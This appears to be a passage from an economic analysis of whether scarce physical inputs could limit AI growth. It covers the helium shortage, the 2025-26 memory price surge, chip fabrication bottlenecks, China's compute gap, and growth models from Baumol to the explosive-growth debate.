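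Losing those projects might not reduce the world's total computing by much. Epoch says Nvidia could cut its prices to keep customers, or companies could build in the United States instead. American gas prices hardly moved, because the country's LNG export terminals were already full and foreign buyers couldn't buy more. Other buyers also wanted the chips that any cancelled projects would have used. Park reports that by October TSMC had examined its customers' finances and power supplies and still expected demand for its chips to exceed supply by even more in 2027.

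The war threatened AI investment in the Gulf more directly. Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres there and threatened Stargate UAE, a huge site under construction for OpenAI. Epoch thought the loss of Gulf investment might matter more than higher energy prices, though it estimated that investment at tens of billions of dollars a year, compared with total AI spending that could soon pass $1 trillion.

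### How large a cut chipmakers could absorb

Chipmakers can outbid other users for helium only while those users have enough to give up. Without Qatar, the world still produces 121 million cubic metres a year, nearly three times what chipmakers use, and about 81 million of that comes from the United States. If a second disruption removed the American supply, about 40 million would remain, slightly less than chipmakers need. Hospitals would then have to go without, though governments would probably intervene before that happened. An American export ban is unlikely, since the United States wants Asian chips, but Russia and China both restricted their exports in 2026.

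Chipmakers can survive a long closure more easily than other helium users can. If the caverns held 42 million cubic metres in March and had to cover the whole shortfall, they would be empty by about January 2027. They should last longer, because some users have cut back and Moody's estimate is a minimum. Once they run out, the world will have about 29 per cent less helium than it used in 2025, but chipmakers can probably still buy what they need. The United States has no reserve of its own to release, because it completed the sale of its national helium system in 2024, according to *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026).

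Estimates of when the shortage will end differ widely. Krugel (2026), in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*, cites an estimate that repairs in Qatar could take three to five years. Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened, though he had earlier expected production to need months to recover. The strait matters more than the repairs, because the lasting damage affects only 14 per cent of Qatar's annual helium exports, or about 9 million cubic metres, according to Fortune. If the rest of Qatar's output returned to the market, world supply would be about 175 million cubic metres, still more than the world used in 2025.

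New helium supply is harder to finance because Qatar could start exporting again, and prices could fall, before a new plant opens. Companies want to produce more helium in Wyoming, Minnesota and Canada, but Kornbluth says that start-ups struggle most with raising money.

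## Memory chips and AI processors

Chips account for most of the cost of AI computing, while electricity, water, copper, yttrium and helium each account for a small part. A rise in chip prices should therefore slow AI more than a rise in the price of any other input. Memory chips provide a test of this, since their contract price rose more than sixfold between mid-2025 and the end of 2026, mainly because of demand from AI.

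### What an AI data centre costs

In Epoch AI's model, a one-gigawatt American data centre costs $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the equipment spread over its useful life. Electricity accounts for about $590 million of that, or 7 per cent. The total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven, which implies that servers and networking make up roughly three-quarters of the cost.

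Morgan Stanley estimates that a rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin system costs a large cloud company about $7.8 million, according to Tom's Hardware. The rack's 72 processors, at $55,000 each, make up about half of that cost, and memory makes up about a quarter. The table applies those shares to Epoch's data centre.

| Part | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Processors | 38% |
| Memory | 19% |
| Other server parts and networking | 18% |
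| Building, maintenance, taxes and the rest | 18% |
| Electricity | 7% |

The breakdown is rough, because Epoch's model is based on an older Nvidia system and the price of a processor may include some of the memory. But it suggests that doubling the price of memory would add nearly three times as much to the cost of AI computing as doubling the price of electricity.

Memory used to account for a much smaller share of the cost of building a data centre. For Nvidia's previous generation of systems, the research firm Bernstein estimated that memory makers received 3 to 4 per cent of that cost, or about $1 billion per gigawatt, as reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*.

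### Why AI takes so much memory

Phones, PCs and servers keep the data they are working on in memory called DRAM. AI processors need data faster than ordinary DRAM can supply it, so they use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of DRAM chips placed right beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron make HBM in large quantities.

HBM needs more silicon wafer area than ordinary memory to store the same amount of data, partly because the thousands of vertical connections through each stack occupy space that could otherwise store data. One faulty layer can also ruin the whole stack. Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as much area. Nvidia's B300 processor carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, so at that ratio its memory uses about as much wafer area as the memory in 54 laptops with 16 gigabytes each.

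The four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) spent about $12 billion on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*. Memory's share of their chip component costs rose from 52 to 63 per cent over the two years.

AI companies also buy a lot of ordinary DRAM, because AI agents run partly on general-purpose servers. To meet that demand, manufacturers have converted some of their flash storage production lines to DRAM, which has made storage more expensive too.

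### The price rise of 2025 and 2026

Large buyers usually negotiate DRAM contract prices every quarter, and the research firm TrendForce tracks these prices. The table covers ordinary DRAM, excluding HBM, from TrendForce's forecast in *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025) to its forecast in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

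| Quarter | Change in contract price | Price level (second quarter of 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | +10–15% | 113 |
| October–December 2025 | +45–50% | 166 |
| January–March 2026 | +90–95% | 319 |
| April–June 2026 | +58–63% | 513 |
| July–September 2026 | +13–18% | 592 |
| October–December 2026 | +10–15% | 666 |

The last column uses the midpoint of each range. Only the change for late 2025, from TrendForce's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*, is an actual result, and the others are forecasts. The actual increase may have been larger. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) cites rises of about 80, 40 and 20 per cent for the last three quarters, which would put the price at more than nine times its mid-2025 level.

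Forecasters initially underestimated the shortage. TrendForce first expected memory prices to rise 55 to 60 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, then raised its forecast to 90 to 95 per cent in *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026). A Micron executive called the shortage "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the industry.

Memory output hardly responded at first. The industry's DRAM revenue rose by 59.5 per cent from the previous quarter in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26*. Prices rose by about as much, and memory shipments grew only modestly.

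A price rise on this scale explains much of the growth in memory's cost share. If memory makes up 4 per cent of the cost of a data centre and its price rises to 6.7 times the old level, the total cost rises by 23 per cent and memory's share grows to 22 per cent. This calculation shows only the rough size of the effect, because HBM is sold under its own contracts and at its own prices.

### Phone and PC makers bought less

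By July 2026, consumer electronics companies were reaching the limit of what they could afford to pay for memory, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026). TrendForce expected higher laptop prices to reduce the year's shipments. The price of memory for phones had risen by at least 70 per cent in the second quarter alone (TrendForce, 2026, *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production*). In October, Su reported that phone production was still shrinking (蘇, 2026, *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

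Memory stayed expensive when phone sales weakened, because manufacturers moved the capacity to servers. AI companies could easily outbid phone makers, who profit from a phone only once, when they sell it. Bernstein expects the newest HBM to cost $53 a gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the 80 gigabytes in an older H100 would cost about $4,200, which the chip's owner earns by renting it out for three and a half months.

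### Whether AI companies cut back

The large AI companies have responded to higher memory prices by raising their budgets, and none appears to have cancelled or delayed a data centre because of them. Microsoft's $190 billion spending plan includes about $25 billion to cover more expensive components, according to Epoch AI. Chip shipments also kept growing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the processors it makes with Google, 65 per cent more than in the previous quarter (Epoch AI's *AI chips*).

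The higher prices take up about 13 per cent of Microsoft's budget, money the company would presumably have spent on more computing if prices had stayed the same. Nvidia seems to have redesigned its product. In July, TrendForce (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia was reducing the memory in its Vera Rubin racks because of the price and shortage of memory. Without the change, memory would have made up 29 per cent of Nvidia's component costs, above the 20 per cent the company prefers.

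Bernstein considers Morgan Stanley's estimate of $7.8 million per Nvidia Vera Rubin rack too low because it relies on old memory prices. Bernstein's own estimate is $9.1 million, including $3.2 million for memory and storage, according to Wccftech's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million*. TrendForce expects high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to cost $24 to $44 a gigabyte in 2027, somewhat less than Bernstein expects. If Bernstein is right, racks will cost 17 per cent more than Morgan Stanley estimated, and the whole data centre about 13 per cent more. With an elasticity of demand of one, AI companies would buy about 12 per cent less computing than they otherwise would. New capacity has been doubling every nine months, and at that rate they would make up the difference in less than two months.

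TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) is more alarming. It forecasts that memory will take 47 per cent of big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while their total spending grows by 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027. These figures imply that spending on everything except memory will fall by about 9 per cent in 2027. AI chips offer roughly a third more computing per dollar each year, so the companies' purchases of computing might then grow by only 20 per cent, compared with 150 per cent a year recently. Such a slowdown would be the best evidence so far for the resource-price argument.

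However, the forecast looks too high. Memory and storage make up only 35 per cent of the cost of even Bernstein's expensive rack, and a data centre's other costs include little memory. Cloud companies also buy ordinary servers and storage systems, which contain proportionally more memory, but these would have to account for a very large part of their spending to bring the average to 68 per cent. Prices are also rising more slowly. TrendForce's November forecast is for DRAM prices to rise by 5 to 10 per cent in early 2027 and by at most 5 per cent in each of the last two quarters (EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026)). The average price in 2027 would then be about 45 per cent higher than in 2026, so cloud companies would have to buy about 50 per cent more memory during a shortage to more than double their spending on it.

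Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle may also be nearing the limit of what they can pay from their own income. Epoch AI expected their combined capital spending to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026 (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). They can still borrow, and Epoch thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI computing. But if lenders became more cautious, the companies could no longer raise their budgets to match higher memory prices.

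### The slowest step in making a chip

Producing an AI processor takes three main steps. TSMC makes the logic chip that does the calculations, memory makers supply the HBM, and TSMC joins the two in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for 2025.

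| Component | World output in 2025 | Share used by the four largest AI chip designers |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $35 billion | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | about 600,000 wafers | over 90% |
| Advanced logic chips | about 3.3 million wafers | about 12% |

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The shortage eased as TSMC nearly doubled its packaging capacity, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. Memory then became the bottleneck, and in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027.

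AI companies have more room to expand their use of logic chips, because they can outbid the phone and PC companies that buy most of the supply. But if AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every nine months, it would grow from 12 to 96 per cent of the 2025 supply in a little over two years. Better chip designs get more computing from each wafer, so reaching that share should take longer. Epoch still expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years.

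Chip factories, or fabs, take years to upgrade or build. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a major upgrade to an existing fab takes about two years, including 12 to 18 months for the equipment to arrive. A new cutting-edge fab takes four to five years. A company that responded to the price jump of early 2026 by upgrading a fab would therefore see the benefit in 2028, while a new fab might not open until 2030 or 2031. TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany as well as Taiwan.

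Both TSMC and the memory makers depend on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, although it had announced in 2022 that it would build capacity for 90 a year by 2025 or 2026. It depends on specialised suppliers, such as the German company that makes its mirrors, so a chipmaker can't get a machine sooner by offering more money unless another customer gives up its place.

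### Why memory makers expand cautiously

Memory makers have often built too many factories during a boom and lost heavily when prices collapsed. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 financial year after pandemic demand faded. A factory approved on the basis of 2026 prices will have to sell its output at 2030 prices, which could be lower. Rare earth refineries and helium plants face a similar risk if cheap supply returns.

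Memory producers are also cautious about expanding because there are so few of them. Suppose three companies each supply a third of the world's memory, and one of them builds a factory that increases world output by 10 per cent. If the price falls by 20 per cent as a result, the company sells 30 per cent more memory but earns only 4 per cent more revenue, because the lower price applies to everything it sells. That could easily be too little to pay for the factory. A newcomer with no existing sales would gain more from building the same factory, but would need years to learn how to make memory as cheaply as the existing producers.

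TrendForce reported in July 2026 that memory makers were spending more on lithography machines and new plants, but it doesn't expect this expansion to end the shortage soon. Its *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) for 22 July forecasts that demand from AI will grow faster than supply at all three companies in 2027.

Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the lithography machines to equip them. Sharing the risk of a glut in this way should make SK Hynix more willing to build, but it doesn't speed up delivery of the machines.

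### Why some buyers pay less than the market price

Several American cloud companies have signed multi-year contracts that limit how much memory makers can raise prices, according to TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026). The sellers give up some profit during the shortage. In return, they get predictable income and some protection from the next slump (TrendForce, *DRAM Market Bulletin*, 1 July 2026).

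Contracts also help with over-ordering, which tempts memory buyers during a shortage just as it tempts data centre developers seeking grid power. A manufacturer that sold to whoever ordered most could build factories for demand that doesn't exist. Memory makers therefore try to judge what each customer will use and divide their output accordingly.

This rationing continues even when prices rise more slowly. Siu Han reported in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (October 2026) that manufacturers were restricting shipments and that industry sources expected supply to shrink by 30 to 50 per cent for two or three quarters. Since the manufacturers are not closing factories, the cut presumably falls on buyers without long contracts, while more of the output goes to servers. The largest AI companies are thus partly protected from the higher prices and shortage that their own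 demand has caused, while smaller ones have to compete with phone and PC makers for what is left.

### Cheap power without enough chips in China

China has plenty of electricity for AI but not enough advanced chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how building so many power plants could help China catch up with the United States. But American export controls keep Chinese chip designers from using TSMC's most advanced production and buying the best HBM.

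In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The researchers counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older model, which together can do as much computing as 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's second Memphis data centre and the largest in the world, though the true figure could be anywhere from 3 to 12 per cent.

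Electricity is a minor cost at Huawei's Horinger site. The site has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Even at the American industrial price in Epoch's cost model, its power would cost about $100 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the construction cost.

Abundant power lets Huawei use less efficient chips. At Horinger, the computing equipment alone draws about 2.1 kilowatts to match one H100, which draws about 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. Huawei's shortage of chips is a much bigger problem than their inefficiency. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is a large part of the shortage in China too. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times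 as much in 2028, when Chinese manufacturers should be making more HBM themselves.

Nationally, too, China is further behind the United States in AI chips than in data centres. It has more than 24 gigawatts of data centres, compared with 56 in the United States, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). That is over two-fifths of the American total, although both figures include data centres that do little AI work. But only about 10 per cent of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72 per cent to the United States. Smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, on Epoch's median estimate.

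The chip shortage in China comes from export controls, so it is weak evidence of what would happen in an open market. But it shows that cheap power can't speed up AI much where chips are scarce. The same power would be worth far more in Northern Virginia, where developers can get chips sooner than a grid connection.

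## What economic growth models say about scarce inputs

Apart from chips, the inputs examined so far make up such a small part of the cost of AI that even a large price rise hardly matters. But their share of spending grows if AI services become abundant while the physical inputs behind them do not, until output can grow no faster than those inputs. Economists have studied this mechanism since the 1960s, mostly with human labour as the scarce input, and it is the strongest theoretical basis for the argument that resource prices will limit the pace of AI growth.

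### Baumol's cost disease

In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol divided the economy into two sectors. An hour of labour produces more every year in the first, which includes manufacturing, but about the same in the second, which includes teaching and live music. Five musicians still need half an hour to play a half-hour quintet. Wages rise in both sectors because workers can move between them. If wages and manufacturing productivity both grow by 2 per cent a year, the cost of making a manufactured product stays the same, while the cost of a concert rises by 2 per cent a year without limit. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

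The effect on growth depends on how customers respond to the higher price of the service. If they buy less of it, it becomes a luxury. If they want both products in the same proportions as before, more and more workers have to move into the stagnant sector, and the economy's growth falls towards zero. If half the workers start in each sector and manufacturing productivity grows by 2 per cent a year, the economy in Baumol's model grows by 1 per cent a year at first, but by only a quarter of 1 per cent a century later.

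American data partly support this account. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus studied industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that relative prices rose in technologically stagnant ones, as Baumol predicted. Their output also fell relative to the rest of the economy, so customers did not buy the outputs of different industries in fixed proportions.

Baumol ignored every cost except labour. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, extend the idea to physical inputs. They argue that even if a superintelligent AI made some tasks infinitely productive, the remaining essential tasks would limit total output. They point out that computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, while power plants became only modestly more efficient. Carnot's theorem makes further gains difficult because it limits how much of a fuel's heat an engine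 can turn into work. They conclude that growth depends on "what is essential but hard to improve."

Carnot's theorem limits how much electricity a plant can get from a ton of gas, but not how many plants people can build, and solar panels and wind turbines burn no fuel. A resource limit on growth has to come from how fast the total supply of that resource can expand.

### What happens when AI outgrows its physical inputs

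A simple formula shows how a small cost share can become a large one:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.95/A + 0.05/E)

Y is output, A is the quantity of AI services and E is the quantity of physical inputs. All three start at 1, and physical inputs initially make up 5 per cent of total cost. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5, so when the price of one input rises by 1 per cent relative to the other, buyers reduce their relative use of it by 0.5 per cent.

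Suppose that A rises tenfold and E stays fixed. The two terms in brackets are 0.095 and 0.05, which sum to 0.145, so output rises to 6.9 times its starting level. The share of physical inputs is 0.05 divided by 0.145, or 34 per cent. If A rises a hundredfold, output rises to only 16.8 times its starting level and the share reaches 84 per cent. Output can't exceed 20 times its starting level, however large A becomes, because the second term stays at 0.05.

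The limit moves if physical inputs grow. The next table assumes that AI services double every year.

| Year | AI services | Output if E is fixed | Output if E grows 10% a year | Output if E grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 19.6 | 49.5 | 220 |

The growth of physical inputs barely affects output growth in the first two years but largely determines it by the tenth. If physical inputs (E) grow by 10 per cent a year, output grows by about 14 per cent in the tenth year, and its growth rate keeps falling towards 10 per cent. The inputs' small cost shares are therefore a good guide to AI growth over the next year or two but a poor one over the next ten, unless the supply of physical inputs keeps up.

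Supply would probably respond, because in the model a tenfold rise in A with E fixed raises the price of physical inputs about 48-fold relative to the price of output, giving anyone who could produce more of them a very strong reason to do so. If the elasticity of supply were 0.5, physical inputs would triple, their price would rise only ninefold and their share would reach 15 per cent instead of 34. The upper limit on output would rise from 20 to 400 times its starting level, though producing the extra inputs would use up about a third of that output. Even a weak supply response would therefore remove most of the limit, provided that it continued over a very wide range of prices.

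Using physical inputs more efficiently also counts as growth in E. As chips improve, a fixed supply of electricity can run more computing every year, but buildings, transformers and copper do not automatically improve as fast.

### How easily inputs replace one another

The upper limit depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, as this table shows for an input that starts with a 5 per cent share and doesn't grow.

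| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Economists have mostly measured how easily machines replace workers rather than how easily other inputs replace electricity or copper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, cite estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour that range from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these as an upper bound for the elasticity between tasks and choose 0.3. For a scarce input with a 5 per cent share, elasticities in that range imply a limit on output of between about 4 and 1,100 times its present level. The range may not apply to physical inputs at all.

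Jones and Tonetti also cite the share of income that American businesses pay for the use of computers, which fell from 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent in recent years, even though computing power grew enormously. That is what should happen when the elasticity is below one, because an input that becomes very cheap then takes a smaller share of spending. But the data come from 2024 or earlier, before the spending boom of 2025 and 2026.

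The study of American industries mentioned earlier is the best evidence on physical inputs in general, and it found an elasticity below one in most industries. Ease of substitution varies widely among the cases in the previous sections. A data centre can replace nearly all its cooling water with fans and a little more electricity, but a chip factory has no practical replacement for helium. The elasticity also tends to rise over time as engineers redesign products, so the low values that matter in a shortage may exaggerate the limits on growth over ten or twenty years.

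Farming offers a longer test, because land is as close to a fixed input as any. Aghion and colleagues note that farming's share of the economy is falling towards zero, whereas it would have grown if land had limited farming in the way the formula suggests. Jones and Tonetti report that agricultural productivity in the United States grew by 3.3 per cent a year between 1950 and 2021, against 1.2 per cent for private business as a whole. Farmers got more from each acre, and people's demand for food grew more slowly than their incomes. AI companies' demand for computing may be harder to satisfy, since it has so far grown every year.

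### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against explosive growth, defined as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. Its main argument is that investment can buy more machines but not more people, and that if AI could do nearly all human work, investment could buy workers as well. More output would then pay for more AI workers, who would produce still more output and also do research.

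Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that this process can keep accelerating only if a 1 per cent increase in all the inputs that investment can expand raises output by more than 0.68 per cent. The threshold is below 1 per cent because new ideas also raise output, even after allowing for evidence that they are getting harder to find.

Under this condition, physical inputs could stop the acceleration. If inputs in fixed supply account for 5 per cent of costs, a 1 per cent increase in all other inputs raises output by 0.95 per cent, well above the threshold of 0.68 per cent. If their share passes 32 per cent, the gain in output falls below the threshold. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in AI services pushed the share to 34 per cent. Explosive growth could therefore stop quite early if physical inputs were fixed and the elasticity were 0.5.

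Erdil and Besiroglu consider land, energy and capital the most plausible bottlenecks. They begin with a rough estimate from history. Economic growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and has met one bottleneck, slow population growth. From this they calculate a 40 per cent chance that another will appear before growth accelerates tenfold.

They also consider how much physical room is left for growth. By their numbers, the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover only 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow about a hundredfold without improving efficiency. At 30 per cent a year, that would take between 17 and 18 years. They judge it "unlikely" that scarce inputs will block explosive growth and put the probability substantially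 below 40 per cent, without giving an exact number. One reason is that measured returns to labour and capital are well above the 0.68 threshold. Another is that a fast-growing supply of AI workers could produce explosive growth for some time even if other inputs were scarce.

On a generous estimate, solar panels covering a third of the world's land and converting a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 22 times the energy people use now. If the economy grew by 30 per cent a year without becoming more energy-efficient, its energy use would reach that level in 12 years. That still leaves room for a very large change, but the main difficulty is building so many panels in so little time.

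Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI learns to do most or all human work. They consider any probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low. These estimates apply only if AI reaches that level, and are little help in predicting growth before then.

In one of their calculations, growth could exceed 30 per cent a year without any new ideas if an AI equal to an average worker cost about $15,000 and the economy saved a fifth of its income. They acknowledge that this leaves out the cost of robots and any rise in the price of computing as demand grows. The memory shortage of 2026 shows that the second omission matters. In their formula, if AI workers cost twice as much, the economy would have to save 32 per cent of its income instead of 20. That is high by Western standards, though some East Asian countries have saved more. Higher input prices could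 therefore make explosive growth harder to reach without ruling it out.

### Objections to the growth models

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) replies directly to Erdil and Besiroglu. It calls their models useful thought experiments but argues that they assume their conclusion. If investment can increase every important input, and the returns to adding more never diminish much, explosive growth follows almost automatically.

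The critique is mainly about the figure of 0.68. That threshold is low only because new ideas make up for diminishing returns elsewhere, and the author expects the benefit of extra research to shrink towards zero without a major technological breakthrough. If it did, the threshold would rise to 1, and even a small share of fixed inputs would stop growth from accelerating. The author also doubts that benefits of scale in one industry apply to a whole economy. For example, a pizzeria may become more productive as it grows, but people's demand for pizza is limited.

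These are good reasons to distrust a precise forecast, but the critique doesn't show that physical inputs are the main obstacle. It puts more weight on technology, institutions and the limits of what people can consume. It does quote the historian Ian Morris, who says the world lacks enough resources "of the kind that we are currently using" to produce 30 times as much. But Morris was describing a century of ordinary growth at 3.5 per cent a year, and he expects people to change how they produce things. If growth were 30 per cent a year, they would have to make the same changes in 13 years.

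Erdil and Besiroglu cite China as evidence that physical capital can grow quickly. Its economy grew by about 10 per cent a year for a long period and by as much as 15 per cent in a single year. The Foundation for American Innovation's author replies that China started from a much lower base. The objection is reasonable, because China could copy what richer countries had already built, and a world economy growing at 30 per cent a year would have no richer economy to copy.

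Cowen relies less on models and thinks the standard ones can't give reliable answers about AI. Much of the American economy is already in slow-moving sectors, often run or subsidised by the government, and he expects Baumol's cost disease to increase their share of the economy as AI improves everything else. He also notes that American growth has stayed close to 2 per cent a year through enormous technological changes, and that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread through the economy.

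Erdil and Besiroglu accept that history makes explosive growth unlikely for a typical new technology. They think AI could be different because no earlier technology allowed investment to create workers. Jones (2026) takes a middle position in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He thinks AI may well speed up growth, but only after it has removed the vast majority of what he calls weak links, the essential tasks that hold back the rest. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but their productivity has not risen in proportion.

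Jones and Tonetti simulated how long removing the weak links might take. If automation continues as it has in American business generally, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects automation to happen sooner and therefore growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links.

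These forecasts of slow growth don't directly support the resource-price argument. The scarce input in Jones and Tonetti's model is human labour, and energy is only one of several limits that Cowen expects. If energy were the only limit and its supply grew by 10 per cent a year, output could still double about every seven years. Growth would stay near Cowen's 2.5 per cent only if energy supply expanded very slowly or something else held growth back.

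### Whether AI can produce more of its own inputs

Most physical inputs are not fixed in the way land is. People produce electricity, refined copper and chips with machines, raw materials and labour, so AI could help produce more of them. Conversable Economist is right that AI won't create more land or natural resources, but companies use only a small part of what exists and can often find more.

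Aghion and colleagues set out two possibilities. In one, a superintelligent AI finds ways to improve physical work almost without limit, so output explodes along with intelligence. In the other, physical productivity has an upper limit that no amount of intelligence can raise. They don't say which is more likely, which can't be determined from a mathematical model.

According to *The Industrial Explosion*, physical production could grow in stages. AI would first direct human workers, making ordinary workers nearly as productive as the best. This could happen quite quickly because it wouldn't require advanced robots. But it would increase production only moderately, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. Demand for more physical labour would then drive the development of robots.

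Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, has estimated how fast an economy could grow if labour were free. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to calculate how long the economy would need to produce a second copy of its factories and equipment. His estimate, reported in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*, is roughly a year, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He doesn't consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier.

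Such growth would require a very different economy. Jones and Tonetti's model starts with $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and 5 per cent of that capital wears out each year. At that ratio, an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would have to invest 87.5 per cent of its output. To bring that share down to a level people might accept, robots would have to get much more output from each machine, for example by running factories day and night. Binder's estimate therefore describes what could happen after robots replace most physical labour, and it is of little use for judging the shortages of 2026.

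Cheap labour would leave several causes of the present shortages in place. Memory makers would still fear a glut, China could still withhold export licences for yttrium, and residents would probably still vote against data centres even if robots could build them faster. AI might help engineers finish grid-connection studies sooner, but many projects would still have to wait for transformers and new power lines.

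## How fast computing can grow, and whether people can keep up

In the growth models, a scarce physical input barely affects growth for the first year or two but largely determines it by the tenth. How soon AI reaches that stage depends on how fast its use of chips and electricity is growing now. Whether people could adapt to the growth that remains depends on how long they take to learn a new trade, pass a law or build a power plant.

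### Present rates of growth

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold since 2022 at full power would have taken about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other server parts. Data centres rarely run at full power, and Epoch AI puts their average use at 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, which would be 18 to 24 gigawatts.

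Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth rates for new computing power and for training. The rates for the largest single site come from satellite images, permits and company statements that Epoch AI has collected since 2024.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5 times | 5 months |
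| Computing power of the largest site | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Electricity capacity of the largest site | 2.3 times | 10 months |

The first row is the best guide to the whole industry. Training can grow faster for a while if companies devote more of their chips to it, and a single site can grow faster if a company puts more of its chips in one place.

The ten-month doubling time for electricity is less certain than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated it from only six records. The first was 237 megawatts at a Google site in August 2024, and the last was 946 megawatts at Colossus 2 in June 2026. Measured from the first and last records alone, capacity doubled every 11 months. By November 2026 Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had taken the lead with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

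Growth in the computing power sold each quarter has already slowed once, after a rise of about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s following the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's newest chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales by July 2026.

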